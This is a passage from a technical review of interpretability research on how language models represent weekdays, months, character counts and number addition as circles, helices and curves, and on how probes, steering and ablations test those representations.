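The researchers trained linear probes on plain addition prompts to find the circles. For each period $T$, one probe predicts the sine of $2\pi n/T$ and another predicts the cosine, where $n$ is the sum. The probes worked best for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the researchers applied the same probes to the weekday, month and hour questions at layer 18, circles with these base-10 periods also appeared, although the probes had not been trained on calendar questions.

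The researchers then used the probes to change the sum. Suppose the two probes for one period place the state at a distance $r$ from the centre of their circle. To set the sum to $n'$, the researchers move the state to

$$\alpha r\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right)$$

on every relevant circle at once. For weekdays, the relevant periods were 2, 5 and 10. On average, the answers followed the new sum in all the tasks.

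This steering worked only with $\alpha$ set to 10, which moves the state to ten times its normal distance from the centre. Results also varied between questions: steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". The experiment therefore shows that these directions can determine the answer when strongly amplified, but not that they do so at their natural strength. The researchers accept that the circles alone may not fully override the later layers, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

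Steering worked best when Saturday was numbered 0. This seems to conflict with numbering Monday as 5, and the researchers have no good explanation for it. But the two numberings agree if the model ignores the tens digit. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 cannot distinguish the targets 0 to 6 from sums of 10 to 16. With Monday as 5, sums of 10 to 16 stand for Saturday to Friday, the same order that worked best for steering.

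A later experiment also suggests that the circles are only part of what the model uses. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B month questions with offsets of up to 95, and it answered 36.3 per cent correctly. They then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to move the layer-18 states towards ideal circles for the named month and the offset. Accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent, even though the training never rewarded a correct answer. An adapter trained on the answers reached 71.9 per cent.

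When Todd and colleagues copied only the cleaner circles into the original model, accuracy rose to just 37.3 per cent, no better than when they copied a random subspace of the same size. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. Training towards the circles must therefore have changed something useful outside them. The copied circles represented the two inputs, not their sum, so this result does not rule out a larger role for the sum's circles.

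### The neurons that add

*Arithmetic in the Wild* traces the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP block of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons there. Each neuron takes two readings of the hidden state, passes one through a nonlinear function, multiplies the result by the other, and writes the product to the residual stream along a fixed direction. The researchers selected these neurons because their output directions lie largely inside the DAS subspace for the answers to plain sums. Fifteen neurons met the same standard for weekdays, all of them among the 28.

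The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group responds at regular intervals and writes to the circle with the same period. For example, in the hour questions, one neuron's first reading is high when the named hour is a multiple of five, and its second reading is high when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Multiplying a wave in one input by a wave in the other produces a wave in their sum, along with other terms. The neurons in a group write in different directions, and their combined output points to the right place on the circle.

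The table shows how Llama's accuracy changed when the researchers set neurons in this MLP block to zero. The calendar rows cover offsets within one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Removing all the other neurons in the block makes Llama miss only one more of the 49 weekday questions. Removing the 28 neurons does much more damage, but Llama still gets 20 right, compared with seven expected by chance. The model must have another way to reach the answer, or other layers must do part of the same computation. When only the 28 neurons remain, most of the loss in plain addition comes from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons with longer periods.

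Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing just this pair shifts probability from the correct month to its neighbours. Nearby numbers lie close together on a circle with a long period, so a separate signal for odd and even helps to tell them apart. This might be why a model keeps circles with short periods.

### What the calendar circle contributes

Because regression revealed a circle for the answer, Engels and colleagues suggested that the models might use trigonometry in their late MLP blocks, as the clock algorithm does. The later work supports this use of trigonometry in Llama 3.1 8B, but with different circles. The neurons in layer 18 combine waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the calendar circle for the answer becomes clear only several layers later. The model seems to use the calendar circle to output a sum it has already computed.

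The two studies agree better about the named day. The circular intervention shows that later layers can read the day from its place on the input circle, and they could then convert the day into a number just as easily as rotate it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* does not explain how "August" becomes 8, so that conversion may well start from the input circle. If so, the model uses the circle to look up a value and does the addition elsewhere.

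Nobody has explained how Llama turns 14 into February between layer 18 and the output, so it is unclear whether the answer circle is only a format. Placing a sum on a circle with a period of 12 would do the conversion, because 2 and 14 land on the same point. The late circle could therefore be part of the calculation. But a true circular conversion should handle 26 as easily as 14, and Llama gets much worse as the sum grows. That pattern looks more like a set of learned associations between particular sums and months.

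Todd and colleagues trained adapters on the answers, one layer at a time, and tested them on sums from 25 to 36, which were not in the training data. Adapters in the first 15 layers (0 to 14) raised accuracy from 28 per cent to between 95 and 100 per cent, provided they were small. Adapters in later layers barely helped. If the errors arise when the model converts the sum, a repair after layer 18 should work. This result does not prove that the errors begin early, because an early change can compensate for a later fault, but it makes the late conversion a less obvious cause.

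The studies also used different models and prompts. Llama 3 8B answered 59 per cent of the 49 prompts from Engels and colleagues correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B answered 92 per cent correctly when the same 49 combinations were phrased as questions. Of Llama 3 8B's 20 wrong answers, 18 were Tuesday or Thursday, which looks more like a default guess than a rotation by the wrong amount. Llama 3 8B's weekday results are therefore poor evidence for any particular algorithm.

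Wording alone can produce a gap this large. Llama 3.1 8B was only 41 per cent accurate when asked for the day of a deadline a given number of days from today. Removing the 28 neurons cut that to 22 per cent, so the same neurons matter even when the model does badly. This makes it less likely that Llama uses base-10 addition only for the question it answered best.

None of this settles what Mistral does. Its answer circle is very clear by layer 25, but the model could have computed a sum in earlier layers and derived the circle from it. Copying Mistral's last-token states into plain addition prompts, layer by layer, would test this directly. If the states for "two days from Monday" and "three days from Sunday" produced different numbers, even though both answers are Wednesday, Mistral would be representing a sum that the calendar circle cannot represent.

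## How layers build and rotate a curve: character counts and number addition

Interventions can show that a model uses a shape, but not which weights made it or what later weights do to it. Researchers study this by tracing circuits, which means following a shape through individual attention heads and MLP blocks. The fullest account of this kind concerns character counts instead of weekdays. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to end a line of text.

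### Where to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline token whenever the next word would not fit. In one test prompt, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring the line to 46, but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line before "aluminum". The prompt doesn't include the limit or the length of each token. Haiku has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, subtract that count from the width, and compare the result with the length of the next word.

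Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width. They averaged the hidden states at layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95 per cent of the variance among them. A linear probe after layer 1 can still predict the count with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.985. It needs only one direction along which the count rises, and a curve can have such a direction while bending through several others.

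Ten latents from a crosscoder with 10 million latents cover the same curve. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the counts grow. Two or three are active at a time, and the ten together reconstruct the curve with only slight kinks. Latents in dictionaries of other sizes had very similar ranges, so a larger dictionary did not divide this curve into ever finer pieces, a possibility that had worried Michaud and colleagues.

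To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues deleted its leading components at one early layer. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. In the prompt with 42 characters, they also subtracted the average state for a count of 42 and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing the state in just six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

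### Why the curve bends

Spacing 150 counts along a straight line far enough apart to distinguish them would make the state vector for the largest count far longer than the one for the smallest. Normalisation before each block would then squeeze the large counts together. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would avoid this but take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without very long vectors.

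The bending leaves a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing: similarity falls as two counts move apart, then partly recovers. They explain it with an idealised circle of points, each similar only to its near neighbours. As with the weekdays, the similarity table is circulant and its axes are waves. Fitting the points into a few dimensions means dropping the fastest waves. Suppose that only two waves remain, with equal weight, one turning 2 degrees per character and the other 10. Two counts that are $d$ characters apart then have a similarity of

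$$\tfrac12\bigl(\cos 2d^\circ + \cos 10d^\circ\bigr).$$

This is 0.38 at a distance of 10 and −0.10 at 18, but 0.65 at 36. Real counts do not wrap around, yet waves describe Haiku's curve almost as well as PCA does. With the same number of dimensions, they explain at most 10 per cent less of the variance.

### How attention heads add up the characters

Each token's starting vector already encodes how many characters the token has. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged these vectors for each token length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages formed a rough circle. Attention heads in the first two layers combine the token lengths into a character count. The heads affect the count about four times as much as the MLP blocks do, so the analysis leaves those blocks out.

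An attention head cannot add up token lengths directly, because its attention weights sum to 1 and so it returns an average. The heads solve this by using the previous newline as a marker. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head in layer 0 attends only to the newline, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20. By about the eighth token, it no longer attends to the newline, and its output favours a count of 40, or eight tokens of five characters each. The output shifts towards 10 to 35 if the head attends to short tokens, and towards higher counts if it attends to long ones.

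Other heads make this switch earlier or later in the line of text. The output of each head in layer 0 lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the outputs follows a curve. For example, if one head's output moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) over the first 20 characters and then stays there, while another's moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1) over the next 20, their sum moves right and then up. Its path has a corner, although each head's output follows a straight line. With more heads and overlapping ranges, the path bends gradually instead of turning sharply.

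Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 read that estimate and the token lengths, and 11 heads from the two layers together reach 0.97. The curve continues to sharpen through layer 3, where similarity falls off faster around each count and the ringing is stronger. The layer-by-layer profiles of table rows showed a similar improvement, but here we know which heads are responsible.

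### How a head turns one curve against another

The width of the line lies on a second curve, at the newline tokens, while the count so far lies at the current token. To compare the two, Haiku uses what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. An attention head multiplies the current state by a query matrix and an earlier state by a key matrix, and the inner product of the results determines how strongly it attends to the earlier token. Suppose that count $i$ lies at angle $\omega i$ on a circle in one plane and width $k$ at angle $\omega k$ on a circle in another. If the two matrices bring the planes together and turn one circle by $\omega\varepsilon$, the score is

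$$\cos\bigl(\omega(k-i-\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

The score peaks when the line is $\varepsilon$ characters short of its limit, whether the limit is 40 or 140. Additional dimensions with faster waves make the peak narrower. If the character count and the limit each lay on a straight line, the score would be a product of the two, which keeps growing and so doesn't peak at any particular difference.

Haiku's weights fit this account. In the residual stream, the probe directions for counts and widths are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but their cosine similarity is never much above 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key matrices transform these directions, the highest similarities are almost 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. The matrices of a randomly chosen head in the same layer produce almost no such pattern.

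A single boundary head responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but together the outputs form a new curve for the number of characters remaining, with 92 per cent of its variance in two dimensions. Here too, deleting those two dimensions had a large effect only on newline predictions.

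At about 90 per cent of its depth, Haiku represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. This lets a flat boundary separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. If both numbers pushed the state in the same direction, 4 characters remaining and a 9-character word would look the same as 9 remaining and a 4-character word. A flat boundary fitted to the average states separated real newlines from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A flat boundary therefore works well, but Haiku may not use this exact one.

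Gurnee and colleagues also tested the account by inserting "@@", which marks positions in lists of code changes, into the aluminum prompt. Heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one now attended partly to the "@@", and Haiku no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of 180 other two-character strings had a moderate effect. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols and separators. Strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

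Some steps remain unexplained, including how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit. Probe studies also risk testing for the wrong quantities. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first, using only probes and patching, because they fitted the probes to quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. They learned which quantities to look for from the sparse features.

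### The same curve in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in several open models, but at different depths. A linear probe for the character count did best at layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B (R² of 0.79), layer 11 in Gemma 2 9B (0.87) and layer 18 in Gemma 3 4B (0.49). The best layer was never one of the first two in any model. GPT-2 had a much weaker curve, with an R² of 0.36, and the GPT-2 models predicted at most 20 per cent of the line breaks.

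All of T-Tech's lines had a limit of 150 characters, so the number of characters remaining was always 150 minus the number so far, and a linear probe cannot tell the two apart. The later peaks may therefore belong to the curve for characters remaining, which in Haiku also forms later than the curve for the count. T-Tech did not examine whether attention heads rotate one curve relative to another.

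Bassi and Tomar looked for such twisting. Qwen's heads preserved order for indentation, with rank correlations of at least 0.77. For number size the correlations were at most 0.23, so the heads were scrambling the order there, which is something other than rotating a curve.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, traced a shape from two inputs to an answer. They gave three models sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and modelled the hidden state for a number $a$ as

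$$h_a = C\,\bigl[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\bigr]^\top,$$

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line plus one circle is an ordinary helix, and here four circles share one line. They fitted the matrix $C$ separately at each layer by regressing the hidden states on these nine functions, much as explanation via regression does.

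To test whether the fit captures what the model uses, they ran GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, on a sum with a different first number. They replaced the state at that number with the fitted state for $a$ and measured how much the logit rose for the correct answer with $a$ as the first number. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

| State patched in | $a+b$ | $a-23$ | $1.5\,a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
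| Real state | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.85 |
| Leading principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix achieved 86 per cent of the effect of the real state, mostly through the circles. For multiplication by 1.5, it did worse than PCA, so the states also contain something the helix misses. Overfitting is unlikely, because a helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still worked on the rest, and a helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. The fit was much less effective for the starting vectors than after the first layer. The number probes of Štefánik and colleagues also failed at the start of the model.

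In GPT-J, the sum takes shape at the last token in three stages:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token.
2. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum.
3. The MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark separated the last two stages by measuring how much of each block's effect reaches the output directly and how much passes through later blocks. Most of the effect is indirect up to layer 18, and more of it is direct from layer 19 on. At some layers, the nine-function helix for the sum restored the answer better than 27 principal components did.

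GPT-J's errors are also consistent with a helix. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46 per cent were ten too low and 28 per cent were ten too high. An error of ten leaves the position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 unchanged and moves it by only 36 degrees on the circle with period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that GPT-J was failing to carry a ten. They attribute the errors to the readout, where the scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of ten.

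Adding numbers along a straight line would have been much less reliable. A line fitted to GPT-J's number states had an R² of 0.997, but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time for sums up to 100, compared with over 80 per cent for GPT-J itself.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the addition as rotating the helices, but they could not isolate the step that rotates them. The rotation is visible in the weights of Haiku's boundary heads, whereas the evidence for GPT-J is that it starts with helices for two numbers and produces a third for their sum. The helix for the sum fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* later traced Llama 3.1 8B's base-10 addition to a few neurons.

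### A comparison that uses a straight line

In the clearest counter-example, the curve is present, but a single direction through it is enough to change the answer. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on choosing the larger of two two-digit numbers, which the model always does correctly. At layer 13, the states for the first number form a curve. The paper uses distributed alignment search to look for one direction, $u$, along which a patch would change the answer.

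For example, Qwen correctly gives 55 as the maximum of 33 and 55. When the researchers set the state at 33 to the value along $u$ that it has for 70, Qwen answered 33. The patch changed which number Qwen treated as larger, but Qwen still wrote that number as 33 rather than 70. The table shows how often patches had this effect.

| What the patch replaces | First number changed | Second number changed |
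|---|---|---|
| Direction $u$ at the first number, layer 13 | 94.0% | – |
| Whole state at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2% | – |
| Direction $v_2$ at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 79.0% |
| Plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ at the second number, layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole state at the second number, layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |

One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the token of the second and writes it along a direction $v_1$. The state there is then approximately

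$$v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ rise with the two numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. In this plane a straight boundary separates the cases in which the first number is larger from the rest. Six MLP neurons in layer 14 respond to particular ranges of the two numbers, and six in layer 15 combine their results into an overall comparison. When the researchers held these 12 neurons at their old values, patching the plane became much less effective.

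The 7.2 per cent figure complicates the result, because replacing the whole state makes the same change along $u$ as the successful patch. The rest of the copied state must counteract that change, so later layers evidently respond to more than $u$. Hindupur and colleagues say they mostly show that these directions are sufficient to change Qwen's answer, not that they are necessary.

The result is consistent with the findings on line breaks, because the two tasks require different kinds of score. A score that keeps rising is enough to tell which number is larger, but a boundary head needs a score that peaks at a particular difference to tell that about five characters remain, and that takes a curve. The result does show that a model doesn't have to compute with a curve just because its states lie on one.

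A model can read order from an open curve along a single direction, because projecting a semicircle onto its diameter keeps the points in order. This method does not transfer directly to weekdays, because no projection of a full circle onto a line keeps all seven days in calendar order. A model could still use single directions of the weekday circle for narrower questions, such as whether a day is near the weekend.

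One curve can also both order numbers and identify them. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a one-layer attention model to output the largest number seen so far. If every number $i$ lay on one ray, at $a_i p$, the score for answer $j$ would be $a_i\,(p\cdot U_j)$, where $U_j$ is the readout direction for that answer. The same answer would then score highest for every number, so the model needs other dimensions to tell the numbers apart. After training, one direction held 70 per cent of the variance and put the numbers in order, while the curve's other dimensions identified them.

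Patching experiments partly confirmed this division. If the largest number so far is 300 and the researchers give it the order component of 800, the model should ideally keep answering 300 even after 500 appears. In such tests, it did so at 40 per cent of positions. When they instead replaced everything except the order component, the model gave the new number 92 per cent of the time. A linear probe predicted the numbers with an R² of 0.98, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the direction that controlled the comparison. Because the model is tiny, these results show that such a division can arise but don't establish that it is common in language models.

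### When a change of plane is the computation

Given these circuits, a low alignment score between layers may reflect a useful change in direction. In Qwen, the first number has to change direction for the comparison to work. At its own token, it lies along $u$, which is much closer to the second number's direction than $v_1$ is. If the head had copied the number along $u$, the two numbers would have overlapped at the second token. After the head applies its matrices, the two numbers' directions have a cosine similarity of −0.08. A probe frozen at $u$ could miss the first number at the second token, even though the change in direction keeps it readable there.

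A rotation can also leave the residual stream unchanged. In Haiku, a boundary head rotates the curves only within its own queries and keys, so the original curves can stay where they are. Someone measuring principal angles between layers would see a stable curve and miss the head's comparison of the character count with the line width. The heads then write the number of characters remaining in the line as a new curve. If the line width is known, this curve carries the same information as the count so far, but a probe for the old curve may not find it.

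A researcher can test whether a circle has been rotated or lost by passing its old points through the weights of the heads that read them. For weekdays, the obvious candidates are the heads that copy the named day to the last token, at about layers 15 to 17 in Mistral. Multiplying the seven points of the input circle by such a head's value and output matrices predicts where the head should write each day. If the measured states at the last token contain a ring in the plane of these predicted points, with the days in the predicted positions, the head has moved the input circle. A random head from the same layer would be a control, as it was for Haiku. The ring alone wouldn't show whether the next blocks use all of it, so the researcher would also need to patch single directions of the new plane, as in the Qwen experiments.

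## A continuous ring or seven separate points

The curve for character counts passes through a natural state at every whole number. The weekday circle has only seven such points, and researchers fill in the rest by interpolation. The arc between Monday and Tuesday might represent late Monday night, doubt between the two days, or nothing. If it represents nothing, the circle is only an arrangement of seven points. Gupta and colleagues count a ring as continuous only if ordinary inputs produce states between the days and those states affect later layers as intermediate values would. Most of the evidence favours seven separate points, but it is stronger for the input circle than for the answer circle.

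### The case for a ring

In the plots by Engels and colleagues, the days formed clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. To test whether Mistral 7B could represent times between those points, they gave it phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the layer-30 states in the plane of the top two principal components for the plain day names. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" version closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. Engels and colleagues concluded that Mistral can map intermediate times to their expected places on the circle.

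Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for a ring in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and took the last token's state at layer 28, late enough for the answer circle to be complete. They kept the first 64 principal components, averaged the states of all questions with the same correct answer, and fitted a periodic cubic spline, a closed curve, through the seven averages. The spline joins each pair of neighbouring averages with a cubic polynomial, and the polynomials match in slope and curvature where they meet. For seven evenly spaced points on a circle, the spline's distance from the centre stays within about 0.2 per cent of the radius, while a straight line between neighbouring points dips to 90 per cent of it.

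They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. The distance between two lists $p$ and $q$ is the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert \sqrt p - \sqrt q\,\rVert,$$

where the square root applies to each probability separately. It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that do not overlap. If Llama were always certain, every pair of days would be 1 apart and the outputs would not form a ring. The ring appears because Llama gives neighbouring days some of the remaining probability. Suppose it gives the answer 90 per cent and each neighbour 5 per cent. The outputs for Monday and Tuesday are then 0.76 apart, those for Monday and Wednesday 0.97, and those for Monday and Thursday 1.

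Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99. Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the last token's state with 50 points along the first curve, from one day's average to another's, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Probability passed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they moved the state in a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. At its closest, a straight line from Monday to Thursday is 22 per cent of the radius from the circle's centre, where little distinguishes one day from another. They also searched for states that would produce the outputs along the second curve. The search started from a straight line but ended much nearer the ring, with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the line.

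The ring is therefore a better route for steering than a straight line, although the comparison was not quite equal. Steering along the ring changed only the 64 components, while steering in a straight line replaced the whole state.

These results are weaker evidence that the arcs represent anything. The curve of outputs is also a spline through seven averages, so between two days it describes a mixture that Llama may never produce on its own. A late readout could by itself make the output change smoothly. Suppose the logit for each day is 10 times the cosine of the angle between the state and that day. Monday then gets 96 per cent of the probability at its own point, and Monday and Tuesday get 50 per cent each halfway between them. The output would change gradually along the arc even if no prompt had put a state there.

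### Plateaus around natural states

Gupta and colleagues tested the arcs with a method based on an earlier finding that small changes to a model's natural states have surprisingly little effect on its output. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated early states of GPT-2 small in random directions without changing their length. For states from real text, the output hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Randomly generated states had no such plateau.

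Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the last token's state after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". For such pairs the output stayed almost constant, changed abruptly near the middle, and stayed almost constant again. They call the flat areas stable regions. Models with random weights did not have them, and the boundaries became sharper with training and with model size. Gemma models were an exception.

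In a small Qwen model, prompts with similar meanings, such as two that ended in "mist" and "dust", seemed to share a region. Sentences that differ only in the day are also very similar, so Monday and Tuesday could have shared a region too.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLP blocks. Freezing the outputs of those blocks removed the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference. The plateaus were also sharper when more layers separated the change from the measurement.

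Layers that each change a state only slightly can together produce a sharp step between days. Let $t$ be a state's position between Monday (0) and Tuesday (1), and suppose each layer replaces $t$ with $3t^2-2t^3$, a shallow S-shaped curve. Over five layers, a state at 0.4 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03. A state at 0.6 moves just as far towards Tuesday. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports evidence of a similar drift in real models, where artificial and perturbed states move towards natural ones over successive layers.

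Gupta and colleagues use low sensitivity as a sign that a state is natural. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports this, because states assembled from sparse autoencoder latents lacked the plateaus that real states have.

The cause of the plateaus is less certain. Heimersheim and Mendel suspected that they arise because networks suppress the interference that superposition creates, and *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) develops a version of this idea in which feature directions are special. A commenter on the first report objected that plateaus could arise without superposition. Heimersheim also acknowledged that the result might only mean that GPT-2 behaves oddly outside its usual range of states.

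### Steps from layer 2 and a smoother curve from layer 28

Gupta and colleagues used 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", with each of the seven days. They avoided arithmetic questions for the main test because these may force a discrete answer. The names of the days take 74 per cent of the next-token probability there, compared with 2 per cent in the templates. They fitted a spline $\sigma$ through the seven averages at the day's own token and moved each state along it:

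$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s.$$

Here $a$ is the original state, $c_s$ is the average for the day in the sentence, and $u$ is the new position on the ring. The formula keeps whatever else the state contains.

At layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, steering by equal amounts around the ring barely changed the output and the late hidden states at the end of the sentence when the position was near a day, but changed them rapidly between days. This sevenfold contrast grew from layer 3 to layer 31. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

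Gupta and colleagues measured sensitivity at a single point with the Jacobian, whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of the layer-28 state for each unit of change in coordinate $j$ of the layer-2 state. The Frobenius norm $\lVert J\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures the overall sensitivity. A small step of length $\varepsilon$ in a random direction at layer 2 moves the layer-28 state by about $\varepsilon\lVert J\rVert_F/\sqrt{4096}$. They calculated the norm at 56 angles and 17 distances from the ring's centre. The norm had seven minima, one at each day. The areas of low sensitivity, which they call spokes, stretched outwards from the days beyond the fitted ring.

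The table shows how many times more sensitive the late state is between the days than at them, for points on the ring itself.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions (Jacobian norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Around the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the space of the seven days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

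In Llama and Mistral, the contrast is large for movement around the ring and modest in the overall norm. GPT-2 XL shows almost no contrast except for movement around the ring, so the evidence for spokes comes from the other two models.

Some of the pattern could come from the output vocabulary, because each day has its own token. Gupta and colleagues removed 14 weekday tokens (each day with and without a leading space) from the output. The response became much weaker but kept its seven peaks, so the weekday logits amplify the pattern without fully explaining it. Random sets of tokens also showed the pattern, and the tokens that followed it most closely had nothing to do with weekdays.

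The spline is another possible cause. Every point on it is a weighted sum of the seven averages, so it stays within the six-dimensional space they span. If natural intermediate states lay outside that space, the spline would miss them and cross a sensitive gap instead. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their result may depend on this method of interpolation. They point out that this would also be a problem for anyone who treats the fitted curve as the model's own representation.

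The difference between layers 2 and 28 does not by itself show that a discrete representation becomes continuous. Steering at layer 2 leaves many later layers in which a small difference can grow or shrink, while steering at layer 28 leaves very few. Shinkle and Heimersheim's results therefore suggest that steering at layer 2 would produce sharper steps whether or not the representation changes between the two layers.

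Natural states are also unlikely to fall between the days so early. Each day is exactly one vector before the first layer, and context has had little opportunity to move it by layer 2. By layer 28, context could have filled the gaps between the days, so the states that real sentences produce there are a better test.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the experiment on the arithmetic questions from Wurgaft and colleagues. The response again moved in steps at the day's token in layer 2, and it was smooth at the answer position in layer 28. These sites differ in more than depth, since the first holds the input circle and the second holds the answer circle. If Llama converts the named day into a number before adding, that conversion might itself round an intermediate state to the nearest day.

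### Time of day

A continuous ring could also represent the time of day, with noon at each day's point and midnight halfway between days, about 26 degrees from noon. Gupta and colleagues tested this with their sentences that pair a clock time with a day, which covered 22 clock hours.

Llama represents the hour at the day's token, but almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday ring. That plane contained only 0.2 per cent of the variation among the average states for each hour, and the main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to the plane.

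In the remaining variation, early hours moved a day slightly towards the previous day and late hours moved it towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The plot from Engels and colleagues showed only the plane of the ring, so it could not show how much larger the change outside that plane might be.

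A small shift could still matter if later layers relied on it. Gupta and colleagues therefore used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They added up the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time and calculated the average predicted hour. They then steered the state at "Wednesday" in three ways, with steps of equal length, at each layer from 2 to 28:

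| Direction of steering | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to halfway to a neighbouring day | Less than 0.02 hours |
| Random direction at right angles to the ring | Less than 0.03 hours |
| Off-ring part of the difference between late and early | 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later |

If the ring represented time, half a step around it would correspond to 12 hours, but the actual change was about one minute. Time information in the off-ring direction at the day's token does influence the prediction, so the test can detect an effect. This result is the clearest evidence against a continuous input circle, at least one that represents time.

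### Doubt between two days

The arcs might instead represent uncertainty, as the smooth change in output probabilities suggests. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts that say how often something happens on each of two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The frequency words ranged from "always" for one day and "never" for the other to "sometimes" for both. They read Llama's layer 28 state at the final full stop.

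As the balance became more even, the states moved towards the centre of the ring along one of the two days' spokes. Their average distance from the centre fell by 21 to 27 per cent (from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius for days two apart). When the prompt favoured the other day, between 76 and 95 per cent of the states lay along that day's spoke. Five other sets of wordings, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern.

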